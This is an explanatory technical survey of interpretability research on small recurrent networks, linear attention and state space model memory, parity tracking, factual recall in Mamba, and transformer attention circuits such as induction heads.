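| Near-equality of the coefficients in the 2 middle regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The third row looks redundant, since the ratio of the coefficients in an outer region is one of the recurrent weights, but removing it would only reduce the total from 40 bits to 36 and wouldn't change the verdict. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. It considers 40 bits a plausible match because training probably had to make the middle coefficients nearly equal. Nobody has measured the bits of optimisation, so the verdict is partly a judgement.

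Neither test requires knowing what a neuron stands for. The estimate is a number calculated from the weights, and the only meaning it relies on is the task's definition of a correct answer. *Competing with sampling* goes further and predicts that the explanation of a large network could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, since an algorithm would read it. A label such as "running maximum" can help an analyst find an estimate, but it gets no credit under this standard until someone has used it to calculate the accuracy.

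The 10-parameter analysis went through the regions one by one, which doesn't scale because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons and takes ten steps, which allows up to 2^160 on–off patterns, though many can never occur. An explanation that checked them all would take far more bits than the weights contain and far more computation than sampling. ARC already considers a purely brute-force explanation inadequate for the 32-parameter network. It used approximate symmetries between parts of that network to reduce the number of cases, and produced two estimates that require different amounts of computation and roughly match sampling. ARC is less sure that this explanation counts as full understanding.

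### A running maximum in two neurons

For the 432-parameter network ARC looked instead for neurons with recognisable jobs. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 turned out to receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. With weights rounded to whole numbers, their updates are

n2 ← ReLU(n2 + n4)

n4 ← ReLU(x − n2 − n4)

where the right-hand sides use the values from the previous step. Neuron 2 takes over the old sum of the pair. Neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new input exceeds that sum, or zero if it does not. The new sum is therefore whichever is larger, the old sum or the new input. For the inputs 1, 3, 2:

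| Input | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The sum is the largest input so far, or zero if every input has been negative. Neuron 2 by itself holds the maximum of all inputs before the latest one.

Neurons 6 and 7 make use of that lag. Their inputs come almost entirely from neurons 2 and 4 and from the new number:

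n7 ← ReLU(n2 + n4 − x)

n6 ← ReLU(n2 − x)

Neuron 7's value is the maximum of all inputs so far, including the new number, minus the new number. Neuron 6 does the same calculation with the lagging maximum in neuron 2, which does not yet include the previous input. Its value is therefore the maximum of all inputs except the previous one, minus the new number. ARC calls this a leave-one-out maximum.

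Neuron 1 leaves out the input before that:

n1 ← ReLU(n2 + n4 + n6 − n7 − x)

Here n2 + n4 is the full maximum, and n6 − n7 is the difference between the leave-one-out maximum and the full one. Adding them cancels the full maximum and leaves the leave-one-out maximum. By then another number has arrived, so the omitted input is two steps back instead of one. With a 0 added to the example:

| Input | Neuron 7 (nothing left out) | Neuron 6 (previous input left out) | Neuron 1 (input two steps back left out) |
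|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Because the last input is 0, the bottom row shows the maxima themselves. Leaving out the 2 doesn't change the maximum, while leaving out the 3 lowers it to 2, the second-largest number.

Leaving out the largest input lowers the maximum to the second-largest value, and leaving out any other input doesn't change it. The ten leave-one-out maxima would therefore identify the largest input and give the second-largest value, but the network would still have to find the second-largest input's position. The floor at zero rarely affects these maxima, since at least two of ten normally distributed inputs are positive about 99% of the time. ARC's handmade network with 22 neurons computes all ten maxima and reaches 99% accuracy.

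The trained network has only 16 neurons, so it cannot contain that whole construction. The five neurons above were readable because most of their incoming weights are close to zero. Most of the remaining eleven receive input from many neurons at once, and ARC could not match them to neurons in its handmade design. Rounding the weights also introduces small errors, which add up as one neuron's description is built on another's. ARC has no estimate of how much these errors matter, and without one it cannot derive the 95.3% figure from the finding that these neurons compute maxima. ARC expects that a solution would have to combine features like these with the case-by-case method it used on the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would carry out most of it.

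### Two readers' descriptions

Two readers took up the puzzle in the comments on *AlgZoo*. The first studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and fitted a formula to the input each receives from the rest of the network, before the new number is added:

a(δ) M + b(δ) max(S, 0)

M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is how long ago the largest arrived. Each neuron has its own coefficients a and b, which change with δ in regular patterns. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variance, and for about 95% in some subsets of the data.

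ARC's leave-one-out maxima are a special case of this formula. The maximum of all inputs except one is M, unless the omitted input is the largest, in which case the maximum is S or zero. For neuron 6, a is 0 and b is 1 if the largest number has just arrived, and otherwise a is 1 and b is 0. The reader's formula extends the same kind of description to neuron 8. But it comes from fitting recorded activations, and the reader could only partly explain how the weights produce the coefficients. The formula also leaves out most of the other neurons and does not explain how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

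The other reader, Martin Keane, focused on position. In this account, the 16-dimensional state moves along a spiral at each step, and the output weights turn its angle, or phase, into scores for the ten positions. The angle tracks elapsed time, somewhat like a clock hand, and that time indicates where in the list a number appeared.

The network needs more than this kind of clock because it also has to tell apart two very similar cases. If the largest number is at position 3 and the second-largest at position 7, the answer is 7, but if they swap places, the answer is 3. Keane found that the final states in the two cases differ by an offset of the form f(m) − f(s), where m is the position of the largest number and s the position of the second-largest. The offset lowers the score of m and raises the score of s. It is about a quarter of the size of the main spiral and lies in roughly the same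 few dimensions.

Keane also found that removing almost any neuron reduced accuracy sharply, so the network relies on the eleven neurons that ARC could not interpret. When Keane set every input except the two largest to zero, accuracy rose to 100%, which suggests that interference from the other eight numbers causes the network's mistakes.

The two descriptions are compatible. One explains how a few neurons keep the values of the leading numbers, and the other explains how the state as a whole encodes their positions. They may overlap, since the time since the maximum and the phase of a spiral both measure elapsed steps. Keane's description covers more of the task, including the step from state to answer. But his formula for the final state covers only two nonzero inputs, a case in which the network makes no mistakes. A full account would also have to include the interference that limits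 the network's accuracy to 95.3%.

Another commenter asked Keane whether the argument could be turned into an estimate of the accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights and not just observed. Keane then worked out which ReLUs are active at each step. Once those are known, the network is linear, and the steps after the later of the two numbers combine into one matrix for each pair of positions. The largest eigenvalue has a magnitude between 0.76 and 1.05 if the largest number comes first, and between 1.37 and 2.91 if it comes second. This is closer to a derivation from the weights, but it doesn't give an accuracy figure.

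### Estimates for networks without training

The 432-parameter network was apparently still unsolved in late 2026. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on 31 August 2026, ARC's Jacob Hilton still described such models as "uninterpreted" and proposed matching sampling as a practical intermediate target. ARC's list of posts since January includes a public contest on estimation but no solution to this network.

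The progress has been on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026) presents a method for untrained multilayer perceptrons. It starts from the distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution of the activations layer by layer, without running the network on any input. For example, if a neuron's input is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output after the ReLU can be calculated directly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. The method tracks means, covariances and higher-order statistics called cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution.

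For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method beat sampling across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Wu and colleagues also proved that for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, while the experiments used ReLU. The method did not require interpreting any neurons, and there would be nothing to find by interpreting them in a random network.

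Two obstacles make it hard to extend this result to the 432-parameter network. The first is training. In a random network, the departures from a normal distribution are small and the low-order ones dominate. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that training can make particular high-order departures important, so the method would need extra input specifying which ones to track. The second is recurrence. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so structure can build up that would be very unlikely in a multilayer perceptron with fresh random weights in each layer. *Competing with sampling* lists random recurrent networks as an open problem and says they will probably be much harder.

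### Turning a recurrent network into a program

Another way to recover a recurrent network's behaviour is to extract a program that does the same thing. *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024) presents MIPS, a method that does this automatically for tasks on lists of bits or integers. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs the task without error. This network is often informative even before a program is extracted. For example, the smallest network that outputs the number from k steps earlier needed a state of k + 1 numbers, one for each item it has to remember.

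MIPS next simplifies the weights. Changing the coordinates of the hidden state doesn't affect the network's behaviour if the weights are changed to match, so MIPS searches for coordinates in which the state's components interact as little as possible. It then rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number.

The central step turns the continuous state into discrete values. When the inputs are discrete, the states a network visits often form a few tight clusters or a regular grid. A one-dimensional state might take the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can rewrite the values as 1.5 × (1, 2, 4, 5) + 0.2 and treat the state as an integer. Once integers or bits replace every state, the update rule becomes a lookup table. MIPS searches for a short formula that reproduces the table and puts it into a Python loop.

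This method produced a program with 100% accuracy for 32 of 62 tasks, not counting tasks that the networks themselves failed to learn perfectly. One of the programs was a ripple-carry adder, which adds two binary numbers digit by digit and carries as people do on paper. A formal verification tool confirmed that it is correct for binary numbers of any length, which testing on examples could not have established.

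The program still does not determine what the states mean. If a network's states form four clusters, they can represent two bits, but there are 24 ways to assign the labels 00, 01, 10 and 11 to the clusters. MIPS tries them all and keeps the assignment that gives the shortest program, although the others give programs with identical behaviour. Integer grids allow a similar choice of coordinates. A later section discusses the general problem of competing interpretations.

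MIPS failed on some tasks because noise in the states put a few wrong integers into the table. It failed on others, including some that ask for the majority value in a list, because the network computed with continuous quantities that do not form clusters. The second-largest task would pose the same problem, since a running maximum of normally distributed inputs can take any positive value. A program that solved this task perfectly would also be a poor description of the 432-parameter network, which gets about one list in twenty wrong.

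## The recurrent state as memory in state space models and linear attention

Nobody has fully explained the 432-parameter network, even though its state has only 16 numbers. One layer of a recurrent language model can have a state of more than 100,000 numbers. These larger states are easier to analyse in one respect, because state space models and linear attention update them linearly. One can therefore write down exactly what each token adds to the state and what a later query reads back.

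### Three ways to write a pair

In these models the state is a matrix S. Plain linear attention keeps its running sum of key–value products there:

S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_tᵀ

Here v kᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. To read the state, the model multiplies it by a query:

o_t = S_t q_t

The result is the sum of all the stored values, each weighted by the dot product of its key with the query. If every key has length 1 and all keys are at right angles to each other, a query equal to one of the keys returns that key's value exactly, because the dot product is 1 for that key and 0 for the others. But if each key has N numbers, at most N keys can all be at right angles to each other. With more than N key-value pairs, some keys overlap and their values mix in the result.

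For example, a state might store value 2 under key (1, 0), then value 5 under key (0.6, 0.8). The values are single numbers, so the state is one row of two numbers. Plain addition gives 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4). Reading with the first key returns 5 instead of 2, because the keys' dot product is 0.6 and the second pair adds 0.6 × 5 = 3. Reading with the second key returns 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2 instead of 5.

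Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, set the updates of recent models side by side. Mamba-2 shrinks the old state by a factor α_t between 0 and 1, which it computes from the current token, and then adds the new pair:

S_t = α_t S_(t-1) + v_t k_tᵀ

With a decay factor of 0.5 at the second pair, the state is 0.5 × (2, 0) + (3, 4) = (4, 4). The older value now interferes less with the newer one, but it has also faded. Reading with the first key returns 4, of which only 1 comes from the value stored with that key. Decay shrinks the whole state, so it cannot remove one pair and leave the rest unchanged.

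DeltaNet reads the state with the new key before it writes, and adds only the difference between the new value and what it read:

S_t = S_(t-1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t-1) k_t) k_tᵀ

The factor β_t, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) describes the rule as predicting and then writing the residual. In the example, the state after the first pair is (2, 0), and reading it with the second key gives 1.2. The error is 5 − 1.2 = 3.8, so with β = 1 the new state is (2, 0) + 3.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.28, 3.04). Reading with the second key now gives exactly 5, but reading with the first gives 4.28 instead of 2.

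| Update | State after both pairs | First key (should give 2) | Second key (should give 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | (5, 4) | 5 | 6.2 |
| Addition with decay of 0.5 | (4, 4) | 4 | 5.6 |
| Delta rule | (4.28, 3.04) | 4.28 | 5 |

The delta rule makes the newest pair exact but older ones less accurate. If the pairs had come in the opposite order, reading with the key (1, 0) would return exactly 2, and reading with (0.6, 0.8) would return 4.4. According to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026), this interference depends only on the overlap between keys, both for plain addition and for the delta rule.

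The example produces errors even though the state has room for both pairs, since a state of (2, 4.75) would return both values exactly. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the delta rule as one step of gradient descent on the squared error for the current pair. Repeating the two pairs many times would bring the state to (2, 4.75), but a text usually contains each pair only once. Once the distinct pairs exceed the state's capacity, new writes overwrite older ones wherever their keys share a direction.

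Newer models combine these updates. Gated DeltaNet, the mixer in most layers of Qwen3.5, applies both decay and the delta rule. Kimi Delta Attention gives each coordinate of the key its own decay factor, and Gated DeltaNet-2 has separate controls for how much to erase and how much to write.

### Recall as hashing

A vocabulary has thousands of tokens, so a state of practical size cannot give each one a key orthogonal to all the others. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) worked out how trained Mamba models perform associative recall despite this limit. They simplified a Mamba layer to a short convolution and a state updated only by addition, without gates, decay or nonlinear functions. The convolution pairs each value with the key just before it, and the state stores the pair.

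If every token had its own coordinate, recall would be perfect. The state would be a table with one row and one column per token and a 1 for each stored pair. For a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, that takes about a million entries. The trained models instead used short codes of D numbers for each value and N numbers for each key, which shrank the table to D × N entries. This works because, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a space of moderate dimension can hold a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another. Koren and colleagues compare the state to a hash table, in which a program files each item under a short code computed from its key. Mamba adds all the items together in the same table, so a read returns the right value plus some noise from the others.

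Rotating the codes leaves the model's behaviour unchanged if the other weights rotate to match. To check this account against trained weights, Koren and colleagues therefore multiplied the weights together into two matrices that such rotations do not affect. One describes how the model compares a query with what it stored, and the other what it outputs on a match. In the trained linear model, the first matrix compared the query only with stored keys, and the second passed on only stored values, as the account predicts. The state itself looked random, but mapping it back to the vocabulary approximately recovered the table of pairs.

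For Mamba, researchers have to derive such a mapping from the trained weights. HiPPO, an earlier method, fixes the meaning of the state in advance, as the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the recent input. With one common choice of polynomials, the first coefficient gives the average over a window of the past and the second gives the trend. Later state space models used HiPPO to set their initial parameters, which training can then change freely. *HiPPO Zoo* (Goffinet, Hanks and Carlson, 2026) adds features of modern models to HiPPO while keeping the polynomial interpretation. In one version, a learned signal lengthens the time step when an informative input arrives, so that input takes up more of the remembered past. The paper tests these versions on synthetic tasks, not as language models.

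The hashing account also predicts how often recall succeeds. With F facts and a vocabulary of V tokens,

P(recall) ≈ Φ( √(ND / (aF + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The first term is the strength of the right answer relative to the noise. The second is roughly how high the noise will push the luckiest of V wrong answers. The constant a is 1 if the sequence ends with a single query and about 1.25 if it contains several. For value codes of 64 numbers and a single query, the formula gives:

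| Numbers per key (N) | Facts (F) | Vocabulary (V) | Predicted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 1,024 | 44% |
| 8 | 16 | 1,024 | 81% |
| 16 | 16 | 1,024 | 97% |
| 16 | 32 | 1,024 | 81% |
| 16 | 16 | 2,048 | 96% |

Doubling the number of facts is much more harmful than doubling the vocabulary. In general, the product ND has to grow in proportion to the number of facts but only with the logarithm of the vocabulary. No code can avoid this growth, because identifying one of V values takes log₂ V bits and a state of fixed precision holds a limited number of bits.

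Koren and colleagues trained models across a grid of values for D and N, and the accuracies were close to the predicted curve. They used the best of several training runs at each point because they were testing whether a solution exists, not how often training finds it. The complete Mamba layer, with its gates and nonlinear functions, followed a curve of the same shape, but they had to roughly halve a to fit the data. The evidence from language models is weaker. In pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, recall fell as the number of facts rose and the largest state retained the most, but many other accounts would also predict these results.

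### Capacity that training leaves unused

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured capacity at the size of a language-model layer. In small models with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, plain linear attention and DeltaNet both retrieved about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. For linear attention, changing the width or the number of heads or parameters made little difference as long as the state stayed the same size. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, each pair required 36 numbers, in line with the slow growth that Koren and colleagues predict.

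The rule implies that one layer of a language model with 340 million parameters can store about 3,600 pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers of that size on sequences with 4,096 pairs. DeltaNet retrieved 3,442 of them and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018, so the rule remained a good approximation at a much larger scale.

After ordinary language-model training, models use little of this capacity. When a DeltaNet language model read a passage of 2,048 tokens twice, it predicted 56% of the tokens correctly the second time. It would have predicted about 50% correctly without the first reading, because much of any text is predictable. A softmax attention model reached 95.4% on the second reading. Fine-tuning the DeltaNet model on copying raised its accuracy to 99.8% on passages twice as long, with the same state size.

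Lindqvist and Orvieto suggest that training on ordinary text does too little to teach a model exact recall. Only 1.7% of the tokens in their sample completed a rare two-token sequence that had already occurred in the same context. To test this, they repeated some sentences during the last fifth of training and gave more weight to tokens that the model predicted better with a longer context. Accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by 18.5 percentage points on average across four recurrent mixers, while general language prediction became slightly worse.

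Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested which components affect recall when state size is held equal. They used one-layer networks with a state of 1,024 numbers and about 29,000 parameters. They switched one component on or off at a time and measured how accurately the networks recalled 32 pairs. The short convolution made the largest difference. The table gives the average accuracy for the two components of the state update itself.

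| Ingredient | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-style correction, without a short convolution | 39.0% | 65.3% |
| Delta-style correction, with a short convolution | 95.8% | 99.2% |
| Decay in DeltaNet, without a short convolution | 56.1% | 51.8% |

The delta-rule correction helped a great deal on its own but only a little once the network had a convolution. The effect of decay was indistinguishable from chance over 20 training runs. The results don't show that delta-rule models recall better as a class. A Mamba-2 layer with the same state size, which has decay and a convolution but no correction, tied with the convolution-free delta-style network in the main comparison (59% against 65%) and beat it in a rerun with additional controls (85% against 70%). Comparisons between whole architectures don't separate the effects of correction, decay and convolution.

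In another test, the sequence contained only four pairs, followed by distractors and a query. Two-layer recurrent networks scored about 2%, no better than chance, at every length from 64 to 256 tokens, while an attention network scored 100%. The best of these recurrent designs had handled 32 pairs almost perfectly, so the state was not too small. Decay is also an unlikely cause, because it should lower scores more over longer distances, and the scores were equally poor at every length.

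The cause was the training examples. When Boesch and Wee varied the distance between the pairs and the query so that some examples were easy, the same architecture reached 100% in its best runs. Seven of ten runs succeeded, compared with one of ten when they kept the distance fixed and asked more questions per sequence. At 512 tokens, all six runs failed when the distance increased at a fixed pace, but all six succeeded when it increased only while accuracy stayed high. The networks were tiny, but in larger ones too, failing a recall test does not show that the state lacks the capacity to pass it.

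### Removing half of the state

A trained model that leaves capacity unused should tolerate losing part of its state. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, started from the observation that the states of trained models typically have an effective rank far below the maximum. Effective rank is computed from a matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in each of its independent directions. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. A matrix with singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 has four directions, but its effective rank is 103/100, or about 1, because one direction dominates.

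Nazari and Rusch then deleted some coordinates from every key and query, which removes the matching columns of the state, and briefly fine-tuned the models. For the results below, they deleted half the coordinates, aiming to keep the remaining ones as independent of each other as possible. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. In the retrieval test, the model has to find a fact hidden in a text of about 4,000 tokens.

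| Model | Test | Full state | Half the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | WikiText-2 perplexity | 16.8 | 16.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Lambada perplexity | 9.7 | 12.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | Average accuracy on general tasks | 59.4% | 58.0% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Retrieval of a hidden fact | 81.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | Retrieval of a hidden fact | 100% | 100% |

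The slight improvement on WikiText-2 probably comes from the fine-tuning. Choosing the coordinates at random worked about as well on the first three tests (16.9, 11.5 and 57.8%), so after fine-tuning it hardly mattered which half of the state remained. The recurrent model could lose half its state and still predict most text well, but it became much worse at retrieving a specific fact. Qwen3.5 is a hybrid and lost state only in its recurrent layers, so its attention layers could still access the fact directly.

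These results agree with the capacity measurements. Exact recall needs a large state, but few tokens in ordinary text depend on it, so average perplexity is a poor measure of how much memory a model needs. A low effective rank also doesn't mean the weaker directions are safe to remove, since they may be the ones that keep similar keys apart.

### Parity and the missing minus sign

Following a chess game or a running program requires a different kind of memory, in which the model updates the same information again and again. The simplest example is parity: after each bit of a sequence, report whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. A state of one number is enough:

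h_t = (1 − 2x_t) h_(t-1), starting from h_0 = 1

A 0 bit multiplies the state by 1, and a 1 bit multiplies it by −1. Starting from 1, the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 take the state to −1, −1, 1 and −1, and the final −1 means the number of 1s is odd. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) uses this recurrence as its minimal solution.

The original Mamba and DeltaNet cannot solve parity for sequences of every length if their numbers have finite precision. Mamba's decay factors lie between 0 and 1. DeltaNet multiplies the part of the state along the current key by 1 − β, which is also between 0 and 1 for keys of length 1. Sarrof and colleagues (2024) proved the result for models with Mamba's kind of transition. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) extended the proof to models like DeltaNet in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*.

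The proof uses a long run of ones as input, so every step applies the same update. If the update is h_t = 0.5h_(t-1) + 1, for example, the state goes from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. Soon the steps are smaller than the rounding error and the state stops changing, while the correct answer keeps alternating between odd and even. With a factor of exactly 1, the state could count the ones, but the count would eventually exceed any fixed precision, and the layers after it would have to learn to distinguish odd numbers from even ones.

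A constant factor of −1 would not solve parity either, because the state would flip on zeros as well as ones. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) points out that many earlier models met only one of the two requirements. S4-type models can have negative factors but apply the same ones to every token, while Mamba's factors depend on the token but are never negative.

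Grazzi and colleagues changed both architectures slightly, replacing Mamba's factor s with 2s − 1 and doubling β in DeltaNet's transition, so that both ranges run from −1 to 1. At −1, DeltaNet reverses the sign of what the state holds along the current key, rather than just erasing it. They trained the models on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on lengths up to 256. The table shows the best score from three runs, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect accuracy.

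| Model | Range of factors | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | none | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Mamba | 0 to 1 | 0.000 | 0.095 |
| Mamba | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.241 |
| DeltaNet | 0 to 1 | 0.017 | 0.314 |
| DeltaNet | −1 to 1 | 1.000 | 0.971 |

With the change, both models solved parity, but only DeltaNet solved modular arithmetic. Counting in threes, for instance, requires a cycle of three states, and repeated multiplication by a real number can cycle through at most two values. A rotation by 120 degrees would produce the three-state cycle. Mamba's transition scales each coordinate separately, so it cannot rotate the state. DeltaNet's sign reversal is a reflection, and two successive reflections make a rotation.

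The theorem is stronger than any ablation result because it covers every possible setting of the weights. It does not show that a model with the wider range will learn to track states, or that tracking them helps with ordinary text. DeltaNet language models with the wider range performed about as well as the originals on general benchmarks and predicted code and mathematics somewhat better. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) trained models on records of Python sessions in which the values of variables appear only occasionally. DeltaNet with the wider range learned to track the values, while transformers failed even when the values appeared often.

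The same work found a limit on what the wider range can do. If the program's steps are random or partly hidden, the model has to keep a probability for each possible state. Every new observation multiplies these probabilities by numbers below 1, so they can shrink exponentially until they are lost to rounding error. The usual remedy is to divide them by their sum, but a linear recurrence cannot do this because division is not a linear operation. Older nonlinear recurrent networks do not have this restriction, though they are harder to train in parallel.

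### Facts learned in training

A language model's weights also store facts from training that are not in the text it is reading. The model needs one of these facts to complete "Michael Jordan professionally played". Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, looked for where Mamba-2.8b retrieves such facts and compared it with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size.

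They used interchange interventions. While the model read the same prompt about Pelé, for which the answer is "soccer", they restored one activation from the Jordan prompt and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" came back. Across 400 facts, two places in the residual stream mattered most: the last token of the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in the later layers. The changeover came at around layer 46, after which restoring the activation at the end of the prompt brought the full probability back. Earlier work on transformers had found the same two places.

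The output of the recurrence had a strong effect only at the end of the prompt, much like the output of attention in transformers. To find which layers use the recurrence to move information about the subject, Sharma and colleagues replaced its input at the subject's tokens with an average value, in ten neighbouring layers at a time. The probability of the right answer fell sharply when they did this in the early layers, where the model has to assemble the name from several tokens, and in layers 43 to 48, where it passes information about the subject on to later tokens. This suggests that the recurrent state carries the fact to the end of the prompt after other weights have supplied it.

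The path is less certain in Mamba than it would be in a transformer, where a researcher can block attention between two chosen tokens. The convolution and the nonlinear function before Mamba's recurrence prevent such a precise intervention, so Sharma and colleagues could only block what a token sends to all later ones. Some of the effect may therefore come from blocking information to the tokens in between.

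They also tried to change facts by editing the weights, for example so that the model would call Emmanuel Macron the president of England. The method, ROME, treats a weight matrix as a store of key–value pairs and adds one product of a value and a key to it. Linear attention makes the same kind of write to its state at each token, but ROME's edit stays in place for every later text. On 2,000 test edits, the method worked across a range of early and middle layers and in any of three weight matrices, with the best results in the matrix that produces the layer's output. Since the edit works in so many places, its success does not show where the model originally kept the fact. The interventions did not show this either, because no part of Mamba specialised as clearly as the transformer's MLPs, which had their effect at the subject's name and not at the end of the prompt.

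Sharma and colleagues suggest that the pattern appears in both kinds of model because both process text from left to right. A model cannot identify the subject until the end of the name, so it cannot usefully retrieve facts about them any earlier. If this is right, the location of factual recall depends more on the order of processing than on the token mixer, though one Mamba model and a few families of transformers are limited evidence for this.

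## What attention weights do and what they show

Researchers often plot a transformer's attention weights as a heat map over the text. The plot doesn't show what the head copies from each position or what information earlier layers have already moved there, so the heavily weighted words may not be the ones responsible for the answer, though many have read them that way.

### Where a head reads and what it writes

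Let x_t be the residual stream at position t. A head multiplies it by three trained matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get the query, key and value. A fourth matrix, W_O, turns the weighted average of the values into an update to the stream. Elhage and colleagues multiplied these matrices together in pairs. Leaving out the scaling of the scores, this gives

A_(t,j) = softmax over j ≤ t of (x_tᵀ W_QK x_j), with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

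output_t = sum over j ≤ t of A_(t,j) W_OV x_j, with W_OV = W_O W_V

W_QK determines which tokens the head reads from, and W_OV determines what it writes. The two are independent, so a head can select a token by one property and copy a different property of that token. A head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions while the residual stream has thousands, so W_OV discards most of the stream's dimensions.

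Suppose the stream has two numbers, and W_OV keeps the first and sets the second to zero. Three earlier tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2).

| Weights on the three tokens | Average of the vectors | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.2, 0) |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | (0.2, 1.5) | (0.2, 0) |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | (0.9, 0.15) | (0.9, 0) |

In the top row, the token (0, 1) gets 70% of the weight and contributes nothing. Moving most of that weight to (0, 2) doesn't change the output, but moving it to (1, 0) does, because the weights add up to one and any weight on an empty token is unavailable to the others. Elhage and colleagues therefore plot each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector, so tokens with little to copy appear faint.

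The split also implies a particular kind of mistake. In a one-layer transformer without MLPs, a head might attend from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep" to help predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But what the head writes depends only on "keep". If it raises the probability of "mind" and "bay", it does so after both prepositions, so "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" also become more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their one-layer models. They could write out these models completely as tables of token combinations, though with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single head's W_OV table has 2.5 billion entries.

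### Induction, step by step

In the same work, Elhage and colleagues described how two heads in different layers carry out induction. For example, given the sequence A B C A, the model should predict B.

In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the token just before it. It copies that token's identity into a part of the residual stream separate from where the position's own token is stored. The later head, called the induction head, forms its query from the current token and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote.

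| Position | Token | Written by the previous-token head | Match with the query "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | no |
| 2 | B | "after A" | yes |
| 3 | C | "after B" | no |
| 4 | A | "after C" | no |

The induction head at position 4 therefore attends to position 2. Its W_OV copies the token at that position, B, which raises B's probability. A standard one-layer transformer cannot do this, because the key at position 2 would contain only B and its position, not the A before it.

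Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. They tested it on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow others would not help. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current one. The weights were also consistent with this account: W_OV mostly raised the probability of whichever token the head attended to, and W_QK mostly matched a token with the same token in the part of the stream that records the previous token. A later correction to the paper described a more complicated circuit. A software bug had hidden some connections between heads, and two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

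Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured this improvement by subtracting the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token) at the 500th token from the loss at the 50th. Early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4. At 0.4, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th, as a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models did not form induction heads, and their in-context learning did not jump.

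The changes in individual predictions also fit this account. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing "The Dursleys" where the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

To test for a causal link, Olsson and colleagues let each head mix the key at a position with the key just before it:

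new k_j = s k_j + (1 − s) k_(j-1)

The change mixes two positions with a convolution, weighted by s, a number between 0 and 1 that the model learns. This gives a single layer the information that induction needs. One-layer models with the change developed in-context learning, and deeper models with it did so earlier than usual. The short convolution in Mamba can supply the same information. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning.

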